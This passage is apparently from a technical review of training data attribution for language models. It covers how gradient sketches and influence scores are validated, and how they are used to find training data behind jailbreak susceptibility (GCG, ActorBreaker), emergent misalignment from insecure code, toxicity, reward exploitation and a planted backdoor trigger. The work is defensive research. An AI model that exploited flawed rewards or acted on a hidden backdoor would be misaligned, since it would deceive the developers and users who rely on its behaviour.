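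Rollouts are harder to rebuild than ordinary batches because the software would have to generate every token again with the same parameters, random choices and rounding. If one token differs, the rest of the answer may differ too. Rewards can also be hard to reproduce if they came from people, from a scoring model that the developer has since replaced, or from tools whose output has changed.

The training logs for *Which Rollout Taught It That?* contained hashes of the rollouts but not their text, so the part of the study that compared individual rollouts had to use new ones generated from a saved checkpoint. The new rollouts can be used to test an attribution method, but not to identify which of the original rollouts taught the model a behaviour.

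The study also tested whether attribution methods could identify the training steps responsible for a behaviour. Methods aimed at that behaviour were 4.1 to 4.9 times as precise as chance. A ranking by gradient size alone, which ignores the behaviour, was in the same range, and it matched or beat the best targeted method on two of the three random seeds. The scores mostly picked out steps at which the model learned a lot, whether or not the learning was related to the behaviour.

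Most other work in this area uses influence to choose data during training. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) estimates the influence of new rollouts and filters them before the model trains on them. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) selects data for reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and describes using influence functions for this purpose as an open question.

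Saving the rollouts takes little space. For 1,000 answers of 4,000 tokens at each step, the tokens and the probabilities the model gave them take about 32 MB per step, or 320 GB over 10,000 steps. The rewards and advantages add only a few bytes per answer. Storing the advantage separately from any gradient sketch makes sense because the developer can multiply the sketch by it later to include its effect.

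## How well do sketch-based scores predict the effect of removing data?

Logged or rebuilt gradients are useful for influence analysis only if the scores calculated from them predict what would happen if the data were removed. So far, the scores can identify groups of texts whose removal changes a model much more than removing random texts does. They are less reliable for single texts, and in the clearest test most of the error came from the influence formula rather than from compression. Almost all of this evidence comes from gradients computed after training.

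### Three tests that measure different things

Some researchers check whether compressed scores agree with those from an uncompressed method, usually EK-FAC. Others remove data, retrain the model and compare the result with the prediction. A third group checks whether the highest-scoring texts state the fact that the model produced.

Agreement with EK-FAC says little about retraining unless EK-FAC itself predicts retraining well. If compressed scores have a correlation of $a$ with EK-FAC, and EK-FAC has a correlation of $b$ with the retraining results, then the correlation $c$ between the compressed scores and retraining can lie anywhere in the range

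$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\ \le\ c\ \le\ ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.3$, that range is −0.15 to 0.69. Heo and colleagues measured only $a$ when they tested EOGP on OLMo 2, but they used retraining in their GPT-2 tests.

Finding the texts that state a fact is a different task from predicting the effect of removing them. Suppose 50 training texts state that a company was founded in 1962. A good search should return all 50, but removing any one of them would hardly change the model, because the other 49 remain. An accurate removal score would therefore be close to zero for each text.

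Retraining tests also differ in what they change. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between removing a text, slightly changing its weight, and replacing the whole data mixture. An estimate for one of these changes does not establish the effect of another.

### TrackStar on pretraining data

TrackStar is the method that Chang and colleagues used with their 87 TB index of sketches. It scores a training text by the cosine similarity between its corrected sketch and the query's. The corrected sketch is

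$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt V}.$$

Here $V$ is the optimizer's running average of squared gradients and $P$ is a two-sided random projection. The matrix $R$ estimates curvature from the sketches, and $R^{-1/2}$ is applied to both the query sketch and the training sketch. TrackStar builds $R$ mostly from the queries, with a weight of 0.90 or 0.99, and takes the rest from the training texts. This mixture reduces the influence of wording that factual queries share, such as "is located in the following country", on the scores.

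Chang and colleagues tested 5,415 factual queries on an 8-billion-parameter model they had pretrained on C4, a collection of web text. They first searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they state, though the model may not have trained on these sentences. They then searched all 365 million C4 passages, using a separate language model to judge whether each passage supported the fact.

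The table compares TrackStar with BM25 keyword search and Gecko, a model that compares texts by meaning. MRR, the mean reciprocal rank, measures how high the first text that states the fact appears in the ranking. If that text is in fourth place, it counts as 1/4.

| Method | Wikipedia MRR | Wikipedia tail-patch | C4 MRR | C4 tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% | 0.687 | 0.83% |
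| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.31% | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| TrackStar without $R$ | 0.300 | 0.71% | 0.252 | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% | 0.338 | 2.11% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding texts that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's top texts raised the probability of the answer more. Even the Wikipedia sentences labelled as stating the fact had a tail-patch score of only 0.52%.

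Many of TrackStar's top texts support an answer without stating it. In C4, 62% of them mentioned at least part of the answer's name, which may make the model more likely to produce it. For a question about a man's native language, the top text said he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess. Other results were noise, such as a page that repeated "English" many times. As models grew and trained for longer, TrackStar's top texts stated the fact more often.

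The tail-patch comparison favours gradient methods, because inner products of gradients at the final checkpoint approximate the effect of the same training step it measures. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) validates a version of the score by retraining from scratch, and randomly chosen texts scored lowest in its tests. But Chang and colleagues did not retrain their 8-billion-parameter model, so their results do not show the effect of leaving TrackStar's top texts out of pretraining.

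### Correcting for large gradients

An inner product depends on the lengths of both gradients and on how well their directions align. If the query gradient has length 1, a long text with a gradient of length 50 and a cosine similarity of 0.02 scores 1.0. A short text with a gradient of length 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.4 scores 0.8, even though its gradient is much better aligned with the query's. Dividing each gradient by its length ranks the short text first.

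This correction made a large difference in the C4 search. Without either it or $R$, the MRR fell from 0.252 to 0.003 and the tail-patch score from 1.95% to 0.04%, often because long, irrelevant texts ranked highest. TRAK also lacks the correction, which helps explain why it failed on the Wikipedia sentences. Its MRR was 0.401 when each query had only 300 wrong candidates, but 0.001 in the full search.

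Dividing each gradient by its length also discards information, since a text with a large gradient may really have moved the model further. The normalised score instead favours texts whose effect on the query is large relative to their effect on the model as a whole. Chang and colleagues would have expected this to lower tail-patch scores, which are higher for any text with a large effect on the answer. Since the scores rose, they concluded that normalisation mainly removes noise.

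Normalising a whole gradient helps little if a few irrelevant parameters dominate it. *Explaining TrackStar from Right to Left* illustrates this with a small digit classifier. With irrelevant large-scale features added to the images, a training image of the same digit outscored one of a different digit in 69.2% of comparisons. Normalisation alone raised this to only 72.8%, but normalising and dividing by $\sqrt V$ together raised it to 95.4%. The author offers the example as intuition rather than evidence about language models.

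### Texts the model has already learned

A gradient can also be too small because the model already predicts the text well. For a token that the model gives probability $p$, the usual cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* compares it with the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$. The two gradients point in the same direction and differ by a factor:

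$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}.$$

The cross-entropy gradient is only 1% of the log-odds gradient when $p=0.99$, but 80% when $p=0.2$. The token that states a well-learned fact may therefore contribute almost nothing to the text's score.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so that the model could have learned them only from known documents. In one task, the model learned functions that always return the same value, and in the other, it learned rules for routing objects to queues. They varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. For the functions, they also added distractors that used the query's format but described something irrelevant. For a fact with $N$ documents, they measured how many of those documents were among the $N$ highest-scoring texts.

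With 50 functions and no distractors, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents per function rose from one to 50, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods, including LoGra and TrackStar, stayed below 0.35. With distractors, TRAK's recall was close to zero. No gradient method exceeded 0.32 on the routing rules. BM25 did well throughout because the function names and rule words were distinctive.

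Using log-odds gradients for the training texts and averaging only the highest token scores in each document greatly improved recall. In one setting with distractors, plain inner products had a recall of 0.01 with neither change, 0.30 with only the top ten tokens, 0.35 with only log-odds gradients, and 1.00 with both. Averaged over all the tasks, the two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

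When each fact has 50 documents, each document may be nearly redundant, so low recall doesn't necessarily mean that the scores predict the effect of removal badly. But the log-odds change also improved results in a retraining test. The researchers removed the highest-ranked texts from FTRACE-TREX, a fact-tracing data set, and retrained with eight random seeds. At the largest removal size, factual accuracy fell by 40% for TRAK with log-odds, compared with 8% without it. With both log-odds and top-token selection, the fall grew from 7% to 23% for plain inner products and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Top-token selection made little difference in this test, so most of the improvement came from the log-odds loss.

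A finished sketch can't be converted to log-odds because it already sums the gradients of tokens with different probabilities. The software would have to reweight each token's loss before the backward pass, which requires a second backward pass if ordinary training supplies the gradients. However, a log made during training can record a text's gradient before the model has learned the text's content. Chang and colleagues suspect that early learning explains some of TrackStar's misses on very common facts. Nobody appears to have tested whether gradients from earlier steps would fix these misses.

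### Random seeds and tiny effects

Grosse and colleagues cite four earlier studies that found influence functions inaccurate for modern neural networks. The more local counterfactual that Bae and colleagues identified helps explain this inaccuracy, but developers can't use it to find out what removing the data would have done.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution*, by Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, gives another explanation: the noise between training runs can hide the effect of removing one example. Suppose the loss on a query has a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.01$ between runs, and removing one text raises the average by $\delta=0.00001$. For the measured rise to be twice its standard error, a researcher would need

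$$n=8\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs with the text and the same number without it, or 8 million of each. If 1,000 such texts have effects that add up, removing all of them raises the loss by 0.01, and eight runs of each kind are enough. A failed leave-one-out test with a few runs may therefore show only that the test was too noisy.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* also measures how removing data changes the variation in predictions between training runs. In a small regression example, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing a different point barely shifted the average but made the predictions vary much more between runs. The LDS compares averages, so it would not detect the increased variation. On handwritten digits, influence functions identified images whose removal reduced the variation between models, and retraining confirmed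 the reduction.

The paper also proves that the unrolled formula approaches the ordinary influence function late in training, apart from components in flat directions. The proof requires training to settle into a minimum with a shrinking learning rate, which language-model pretraining usually does not do, but it does not require a single best set of parameters. In a regression on concrete strength, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training.

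### Removing groups of sentences

Two 2026 studies of grammar avoid the problem of tiny effects by removing many sentences at once. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Their test works as follows:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and find the training sentences that contain it.
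2. Train one model on all the data and another without those sentences.
3. Keep the queries that only the model trained on all the data gets right.
4. Check how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each query contain the property.

They searched about 5 million sentences with plain gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, all using compressed gradients. Each grammar query paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They ranked each training sentence by the difference between its scores for the two versions. The table shows the share of the top ten sentences that contained the property being tested, for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens of public text (Common Corpus) and 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

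| Property | Best gradient method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few", not "there are all" | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | Up to 51% | Lower |
| "Himself" and similar words | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar did best on facts, while plain gradient similarity was weakest. BM25's result on facts is partly due to the scoring method. The two versions of a factual query differ only in the answer, so subtracting their scores leaves little except matches to that word. BM25 did much better when the researchers ranked by the correct version's score alone.

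For facts about Wikipedia entities, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Very short texts without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the top results. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to normalisation, which gives a single name more weight in a short sentence. Normalising to correct a bias towards long texts can therefore create a bias towards short ones.

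Facts were also harder to isolate. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points, and just 52 facts from Common Corpus and 261 from Wikipedia passed the third step. The study used one random seed per data size.

A sentence without the chosen property may still be a correct answer, because it may have taught the pattern indirectly. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (*Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, 2026) tested such sentences by removing them. They trained five models with about 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they ranked the sentences with EK-FAC, set aside those that directly showed the pattern, and removed the 60,000 highest-scoring of the rest, about 2.5% of the data.

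They then retrained each model with the same starting weights and data order, and tested it on sentence pairs not used in the ranking. For every phenomenon and every model, removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The effect was also specific to the phenomenon, since removing the evidence for a different one lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points.

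Word overlap doesn't explain this result. Removing 60,000 sentences that BM25 chose did less damage, although they shared far more vocabulary with the queries. The sentences EK-FAC chose more often shared part of the queries' grammatical structure. They met the conditions for a phenomenon at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random group. This suggests that some of the apparent misses in the study by Sindlinger and colleagues were real influences.

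The retraining result is strong evidence that influence scores can select important data, but the experiment tested 60,000 sentences as a group, not their ranking within it. The experiment also used small models that went through the data 40 times. It computed the scores with Kronfluence, which doesn't compress training gradients, so a sketch might select a less effective group.

### When attribution methods disagree

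Two methods can perform equally well on average while selecting different texts. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings or word overlap. The study fine-tuned seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each of five data sets and used 1,000 documents for each combination.

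Methods of different kinds agreed weakly. Rankings from gradients had almost no correlation with those from embeddings, and plain gradient similarity had almost no rank correlation with the method that uses inverse curvature. For any two texts, though, one method's scores usually predicted which text another method ranked higher. Only methods of the same kind consistently predicted each other's order with more than 75% accuracy.

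Schoenegger and Roth interpret this as agreement on pairs but not on the full ranking. A difference in sign may explain it better. The pairwise test fits a separate weight for each query, and that weight can be negative, so exactly opposite rankings count as perfectly predictable from each other. An accuracy of 75% on random pairs implies a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.5 or −0.5 for that query. If the average correlation is near zero, the sign probably varies between queries or models.

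The study didn't involve removing data and retraining, so it can't show which method is right. It does show that using keyword search to shorten the list before calculating gradient scores may discard texts that would have ranked highly. Schoenegger and Roth recommend filtering with a gradient method that needs less compute instead.

### Errors from compression and errors that remain

Using full gradients instead of sketches would remove chance matches between them, the merging of steep and flat directions, and rounding errors. It would not restore the gradients of texts the model has already learned, correct for gradient size, or account for later training and random seeds. Groups of texts whose combined effect differs from the sum of their individual effects would also remain a problem.

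Quirke and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of the two kinds of error. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, retrained it 400 times on subsets of the data, and measured the LDS for 50 queries.

| Method | Training information used | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Exact derivative of the whole run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Full gradients at one checkpoint | 0.257 |
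| TrackStar | 1,024 numbers per layer at one checkpoint | 0.184 |

The gap between TrackStar and EK-FAC is 0.07, and the gap between EK-FAC and MAGIC is 0.73. Compression explains at most part of the smaller gap, because TrackStar also estimates curvature differently and normalises its gradients. MAGIC's score is nearly perfect, so retraining noise and adding up individual effects can't have caused much of the larger gap. But MAGIC has the advantage of following the particular run that the test repeats.

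Compression may reduce accuracy more in larger models. *dattri-LLM* reports that, in short training runs, projected EK-FAC scores had a correlation with the effects of leaving out single texts of 0.699 for GPT-2, 0.420 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.303 for OLMo-3-7B. Compared with full-size EK-FAC, projection slightly raised the correlation for GPT-2 and barely changed it for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but lowered it by about a quarter for OLMo-3-7B. Very short sketches can reduce accuracy much more, as the LoRIF tests on GPT-2 showed.

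A longer sketch can't correct errors in the influence formula. Chen and colleagues point out that MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for every prediction. For many queries, it is more practical to use sketches to find candidate texts, then remove them as a group from a smaller training run and measure the effect.

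## Can the scores find the training data behind harmful behaviour?

Researchers also remove high-scoring texts as a group and retrain the model to test whether influence scores can trace harmful behaviour. In several fine-tuning experiments, removing the highest-scoring examples made the model safer than removing random ones. The improvements were partial, though, and simpler methods sometimes worked just as well. The studies all computed gradients in separate passes, either at a finished checkpoint or on a smaller model, rather than using a log recorded during training.

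### Turning a behaviour into a query

Computing an influence score requires a query gradient, so the behaviour has to be expressed as a differentiable number. The table shows four ways to do this. $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ with $c$, and $a_\ell(x)$ is the vector of internal values (activations) at layer $\ell$.

| Query | Gradient |
|---|---|
| One chosen output | $\nabla\log p(c\mid x)$ |
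| Average over $K$ prompts | $\frac1K\sum_k\nabla\log p(c_k\mid x_k)$ |
| Contrast between harmful and safe outputs | $\bar g_{\text{harm}}-\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ |
| Internal direction $v$ | $\nabla\big(v^\top a_\ell(x)\big)$ |

The simplest query is a single output, but the scores often reflect its incidental wording. In an example from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a model answered a question about revenge with violent advice and mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to training texts about legal terms and tax relief.

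Averaging over many outputs reduces the effect of any one output's wording. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) used toxic completions from a public benchmark because its own model's completions were too rarely toxic and too similar to each other. But all the averaged completions still share features unrelated to toxicity, such as common words and punctuation.

Scoring texts against the difference between a harmful answer and a safe one cancels these shared features. Suppose one parameter makes a model give advice and another makes the advice harmful. A harmful answer becomes more likely if the parameters move by (5, 1), and a safe one if they move by (5, −1). Training on an ordinary advice text moves the parameters by (3, 0), and training on a harmful one moves them by (1, 1). The ordinary text scores 15 against the harmful answer alone, and the harmful text scores 6. When both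 are scored against the difference between the two answers, (0, 2), the ordinary text scores 0 and the harmful text scores 2.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, build the contrast from the model's own answers. They sample ten answers to each question and have a language model rate each answer's alignment with human values from 0 to 9. For a misalignment query, they weight each answer's gradient by the question's average rating minus that answer's rating, so three answers rated 1, 2 and 9 would get weights of 3, 2 and −5.

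An internal direction represents a concept such as "evil" in a model's activations. Researchers can find one at layer $\ell$ by comparing that layer's activations on evil and ordinary answers. The query then measures how strongly the activations point in that direction. Parameters above layer $\ell$ can't affect those activations, so a log that covers only the model's last few layers can't be used for a direction in an earlier layer.

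All four queries produce a vector with one entry per parameter, so any of them can be compared with a log of sketches.

### Filtering a real fine-tuning set

Fine-tuning can make a model easier to misuse even if no training example looks harmful. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which He and colleagues chose 100 harmless-looking examples by their gradients. Fine-tuning on these examples raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

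Reddy and colleagues looked for such examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning set of 939,343 examples. Nobody had planted harmful data in it. Their method simplifies LoRIF and works as follows:

1. Run each example through Qwen 3 0.6B, a small model, and compute gradients only in its last four blocks of layers.
2. Compress each layer's gradient as LoRIF does, to two vectors of 32 numbers each.
3. Do the same for 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a public safety data set, and group them into clusters.
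4. Score each training example by its similarity to the nearest cluster.
5. Remove the highest-scoring 20% and fine-tune other models on the rest.

Averaging gradients from different kinds of harm can cancel them out, which clustering avoids. For example, if two kinds of harm have gradients of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), their average is zero and matches neither.

The software calculates the similarities directly from the stored vectors and leaves out curvature, since a ranking is enough. Processing all of Tulu 3 took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. If the sketches cover all seven linear layers in each block, the store takes about 7 GB at four bytes per number.

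The next table shows the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. A lower rate is better. Each figure is the average over three training runs.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | OLMo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
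| 20% removed by a language-model judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% removed by He and colleagues' method | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| 20% removed by gradient similarity | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

Gradient filtering lowered the success rate by 5 to 11 percentage points compared with training on the full data set. It also lowered the success rate of ActorBreaker, which leads up to a harmful request through several innocent-looking questions, by 3 to 7 points. Scores for mathematics, programming and general knowledge mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data. Refusal rates for harmless questions changed by less than 4 points, so the filtered models didn't become safer by refusing everything.

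The judge does better when it removes less data. For Llama 3.2 1B, its best result was 35.0%, with 10% of the data removed. Gradient filtering reached 33.7% at that level, a difference within the margin of error, and its best result was 30.3%, with 20% removed. Removing 40% raised the rate to 39.0%, no better than using all the data.

Much of the removed data came from subsets meant to make models safer. The filter removed 39% of WildJailbreak and 41% of WildGuardMix, including some refusals of harmful requests, but only 8% of one mathematics subset. The query contained only unsafe responses, so it may have matched examples about harmful subjects as well as examples that comply with harmful requests. The method from He et al. subtracts the gradient of safe responses, which should cancel the effect of the subject, but it worked less well for all four models.

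Among ordinary examples, the filter tended to select Python error messages and simple requests to write a function. Reddy and colleagues say that very direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately, but they call these patterns only suggestive. They didn't retrain the model with one kind of example removed at a time.

### Planted insecure code

Researchers can plant data in the training set to check the scores against a known answer. Most studies that do this use emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

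In a test that involved no retraining, Reddy and colleagues took two models that others had fine-tuned on insecure code and compared the gradients of the models' harmful answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programs. A random insecure program outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time for the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small and 60.4% of the time for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance.

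Gradients from the original models, before fine-tuning on the insecure code, gave only 43.1% and 55.2%. The connection therefore seems to develop during fine-tuning. A training-time log would record the first examples while the model was still close to its original state, so it might miss a connection that could be found by computing gradients at the final checkpoint, though nobody appears to have tested this.

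### Concept Influence and its shortcuts

Kowal and colleagues, from the non-profit FAR.AI and other groups, used planted data with retraining. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four data sets. Half of each set was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to school mathematics problems. A language model rated the fine-tuned models for two traits, "evil" and sycophancy.

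Concept Influence is the ordinary influence function with an internal direction $v$ as the query. Two shortcuts follow from it, projection difference and vector filter. Leaving out the curvature and ignoring how the parameters connect the query to the training example reduces the score to $v^\top\nabla_{a_\ell}L(z)$, which measures how far the example pushes the activations along $v$. Projection difference approximates that push by subtracting the activations for the model's own answer from those for the training answer. Vector filter skips the model's answer and measures how far the training text's activations point along $v$.

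| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s |
| Projection difference | 142 s |
| Vector filter | 57 s |

The times for the two influence methods leave out fitting the curvature.

Removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced the traits more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. Training only on the top examples strengthened the traits. Qwen's evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full insecure-code set and about 10 after training on a high-scoring subset.

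The shortcuts worked well when the bad data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice, and sometimes beat both influence methods. They were less reliable for the mathematics mistakes, where vector filter sometimes failed completely. Measuring how evil a text looks doesn't help much when the text is just incorrect mathematics, but gradients can still show how training on it changes the model.

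### How much a filter can remove

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, so every example was harmful. About 45% of the model's answers to the test questions were then misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Each figure comes from 12 retraining runs.

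This study is especially relevant to logging because it compared gradient sketches with EK-FAC. Cosine similarity between random-projection sketches separated the examples almost as well as EK-FAC did. The sketches covered only the small LoRA matrices that fine-tuning had changed.

The drop from 45% to 40% is small because the examples are redundant. Training on a random 5% of the data, or 295 examples, made the model slightly more misaligned than training on the full set did. A filter that removes the worst 20% still leaves 4,720 examples, 16 times as many as in that random sample.

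Scores from one model also worked less well for another. In the test on Tulu 3, by contrast, gradients from a single small model helped across three model families. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link between narrow bad data and broad misalignment depends more on the particular model.

### Toxic text in pretraining data

Coalson and colleagues tested influence functions on pretraining by training small models from scratch on 1 billion tokens of ordinary web text, with no planted examples, and scoring the data with EK-FAC. Their first attempt used an average toxic query and removed whole texts. For a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, removing up to 10% of the texts reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the texts reduced toxicity by a third but made the model much less fluent.

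IF-Guide, the method they developed next, uses a contrast between toxic and safe completions and scores every token separately. It selects high-scoring tokens, mainly in texts that have many of them, along with their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the data. It then keeps these tokens in the training set and penalises the model for predicting them. If $T$ is the set of selected tokens, the loss is

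$$-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p(x_j)+\sum_{j\in T}\log p(x_j),$$

where $p(x_j)$ is the probability of token $j$ given the text before it.

The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. A prompt counts as toxic if at least one of 25 completions is toxic.

| Training data | Toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 59.1% | 18.7 |
| Texts with banned words removed | 44.8% | 18.5 |
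| Texts flagged by a toxicity classifier removed | 35.7% | 18.6 |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.2 |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity far more than the filters did. Some of this advantage probably comes from its penalty, which trained the model against toxic text, whereas the filters only removed text. IF-Guide also made the model noticeably less fluent. Applying the penalty in further training of finished models still cut toxicity severalfold, with almost no loss of fluency.

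A log of finished sketches couldn't supply the token scores, but it could narrow the search to a shortlist of texts, whose gradients the software could then recompute token by token.

### Reading the highest-scoring examples

Li and colleagues used LoRIF to audit real fine-tuning data for OLMo-3-7B, but checked the results only by inspection. They looked for examples that both LoRIF and LoGra ranked first for many queries, but that a search using the model's internal representations did not find.

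In one such example, the user asks for a discriminatory speech set in a fictional future. The assistant reasons about safety, adds a disclaimer and then writes the speech. The example ranked first for queries about quite different sensitive subjects, including the psychological effects of verbal abuse and a legal negligence case. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a general habit of adding a disclaimer and then complying.

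A developer could replace the answer with a refusal and test the model again. But the researchers chose this example because it was striking, and they didn't retrain the model without it. An example that ranks first for many different queries may also simply have an unusually large gradient, which is a known problem with unnormalised scores.

### Gradients or a simpler search?

The simpler alternatives search by keywords, by embeddings or activations, or with a language model that reads each text. The studies don't give every method the same amount of compute, but some rough comparisons are possible.

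On Tulu 3, gradient filtering gave better results than filtering with the judge, and it took less computation. The judge had 8 billion parameters and the gradient model had 0.6 billion, so judging took roughly ten times as much computation per token.

Activations did better on OASST1, a set of real conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When Kowal and colleagues trained on only the 5% of examples that vector filter rated safest, the score was 0.8, and the model followed instructions as well as it did with the full set. Vector filter beat both influence methods here and used about a twentieth of the computation, although the evil scores were low throughout.

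Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* also found activations useful on real data. OLMo 2 7B started to comply with some harmful requests during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Retraining it without the data that a probe of its activations had flagged significantly reduced this behaviour.

Li and colleagues compared LoRIF with the activation search on OLMo-3-7B. A language model rated the relevance of each method's top result from 1 to 5.

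| Method | Storage | Time for 1,000 queries | Relevance | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation search | 17 GiB | 7 s | 2.83 | 0.144% |
| LoGra | 1,639 GiB | 782 s | 2.49 | 0.546% |
| LoRIF, large sketches | 647 GiB | 470 s | 3.04 | 0.986% |

Activation search found texts nearly as relevant as those LoRIF found, using 1/38 of the storage, but training on them had much less effect on the model's answers. The tail-patch score, which measures this effect, favours gradient methods, so the real difference may be smaller.

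If the harm is visible in the text, a classifier may be enough. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice equally, the safety classifier WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, and better than EK-FAC did. When all the advice was bad, WildGuard was worse at finding the examples that mattered most. Moderation classifiers also cover only predefined categories of harm, as *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* points out. It therefore makes sense to start with a classifier or activation search and use gradients for data that looks harmless.

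### Influence spread over too many examples

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tested whether language-model judges, probes and gradient methods, including EK-FAC, could find the training data behind behaviours of OLMo models. For most behaviours, filtering with any of these methods worked no better than removing random data. For example, removing the top-ranked 10% of documents didn't make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern".

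The methods did work when the researchers planted misaligned examples among harmless ones. The language-model judge did best, followed by a probe. Success on planted data is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on behaviour that arises naturally.

If 100,000 examples each contribute equally to a behaviour, removing any 10,000 leaves 90% of the total influence. The remaining examples may be more than enough to teach the behaviour, as they were with the bad career advice. Accurate scores can't solve this, because no small group of examples is responsible for the behaviour.

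The cause may also lie outside the data being searched. The same researchers found that training on a narrow subset, such as coding problems alone, could reproduce most of the model's general assistant-like behaviours. The model may already have learned these behaviours in pretraining, so that almost any fine-tuning would bring them out. If so, tracing them would require gradients from pretraining.

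### Reinforcement learning

None of these studies traces behaviour that a model learned through reinforcement learning. Such behaviour may come from a faulty reward rather than from text a person wrote. Paulo and colleagues cite work in which models that learned to exploit flaws in their rewards became misaligned more generally.

A gradient log could help find answers that earned high rewards by exploiting such a flaw. Fixing the reward would be more effective than removing those answers, because the model could find the same exploit again in later attempts.

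### Behaviour nobody has elicited

A developer can build a query without first catching the model misbehaving. In the Tulu 3 experiment, for example, the unsafe responses came from an existing data set. But someone then has to guess what the harmful output would look like, and a wrong guess can produce misleading scores. When Reddy and colleagues used the misaligned Qwen model to score secure and insecure code against Mistral's harmful answers instead of Qwen's own, the secure programs scored higher about three-quarters of the time.

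Backdoors are even harder to trace, because the behaviour appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Kowal and colleagues tested a backdoor in a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They trained the model to produce hostile text after a trigger, then looked for internal features that were new to the backdoored model. When they used these features as queries, the planted examples ranked near the top, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, where 1 is perfect.

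The search needed the model from before and after the backdoor training and clean data for comparison, but no information about the trigger or the hostile text. A developer who saves checkpoints between training stages could supply both models. However, the test covered only one conspicuous backdoor in a tiny model, and the researchers didn't remove the examples and retrain.
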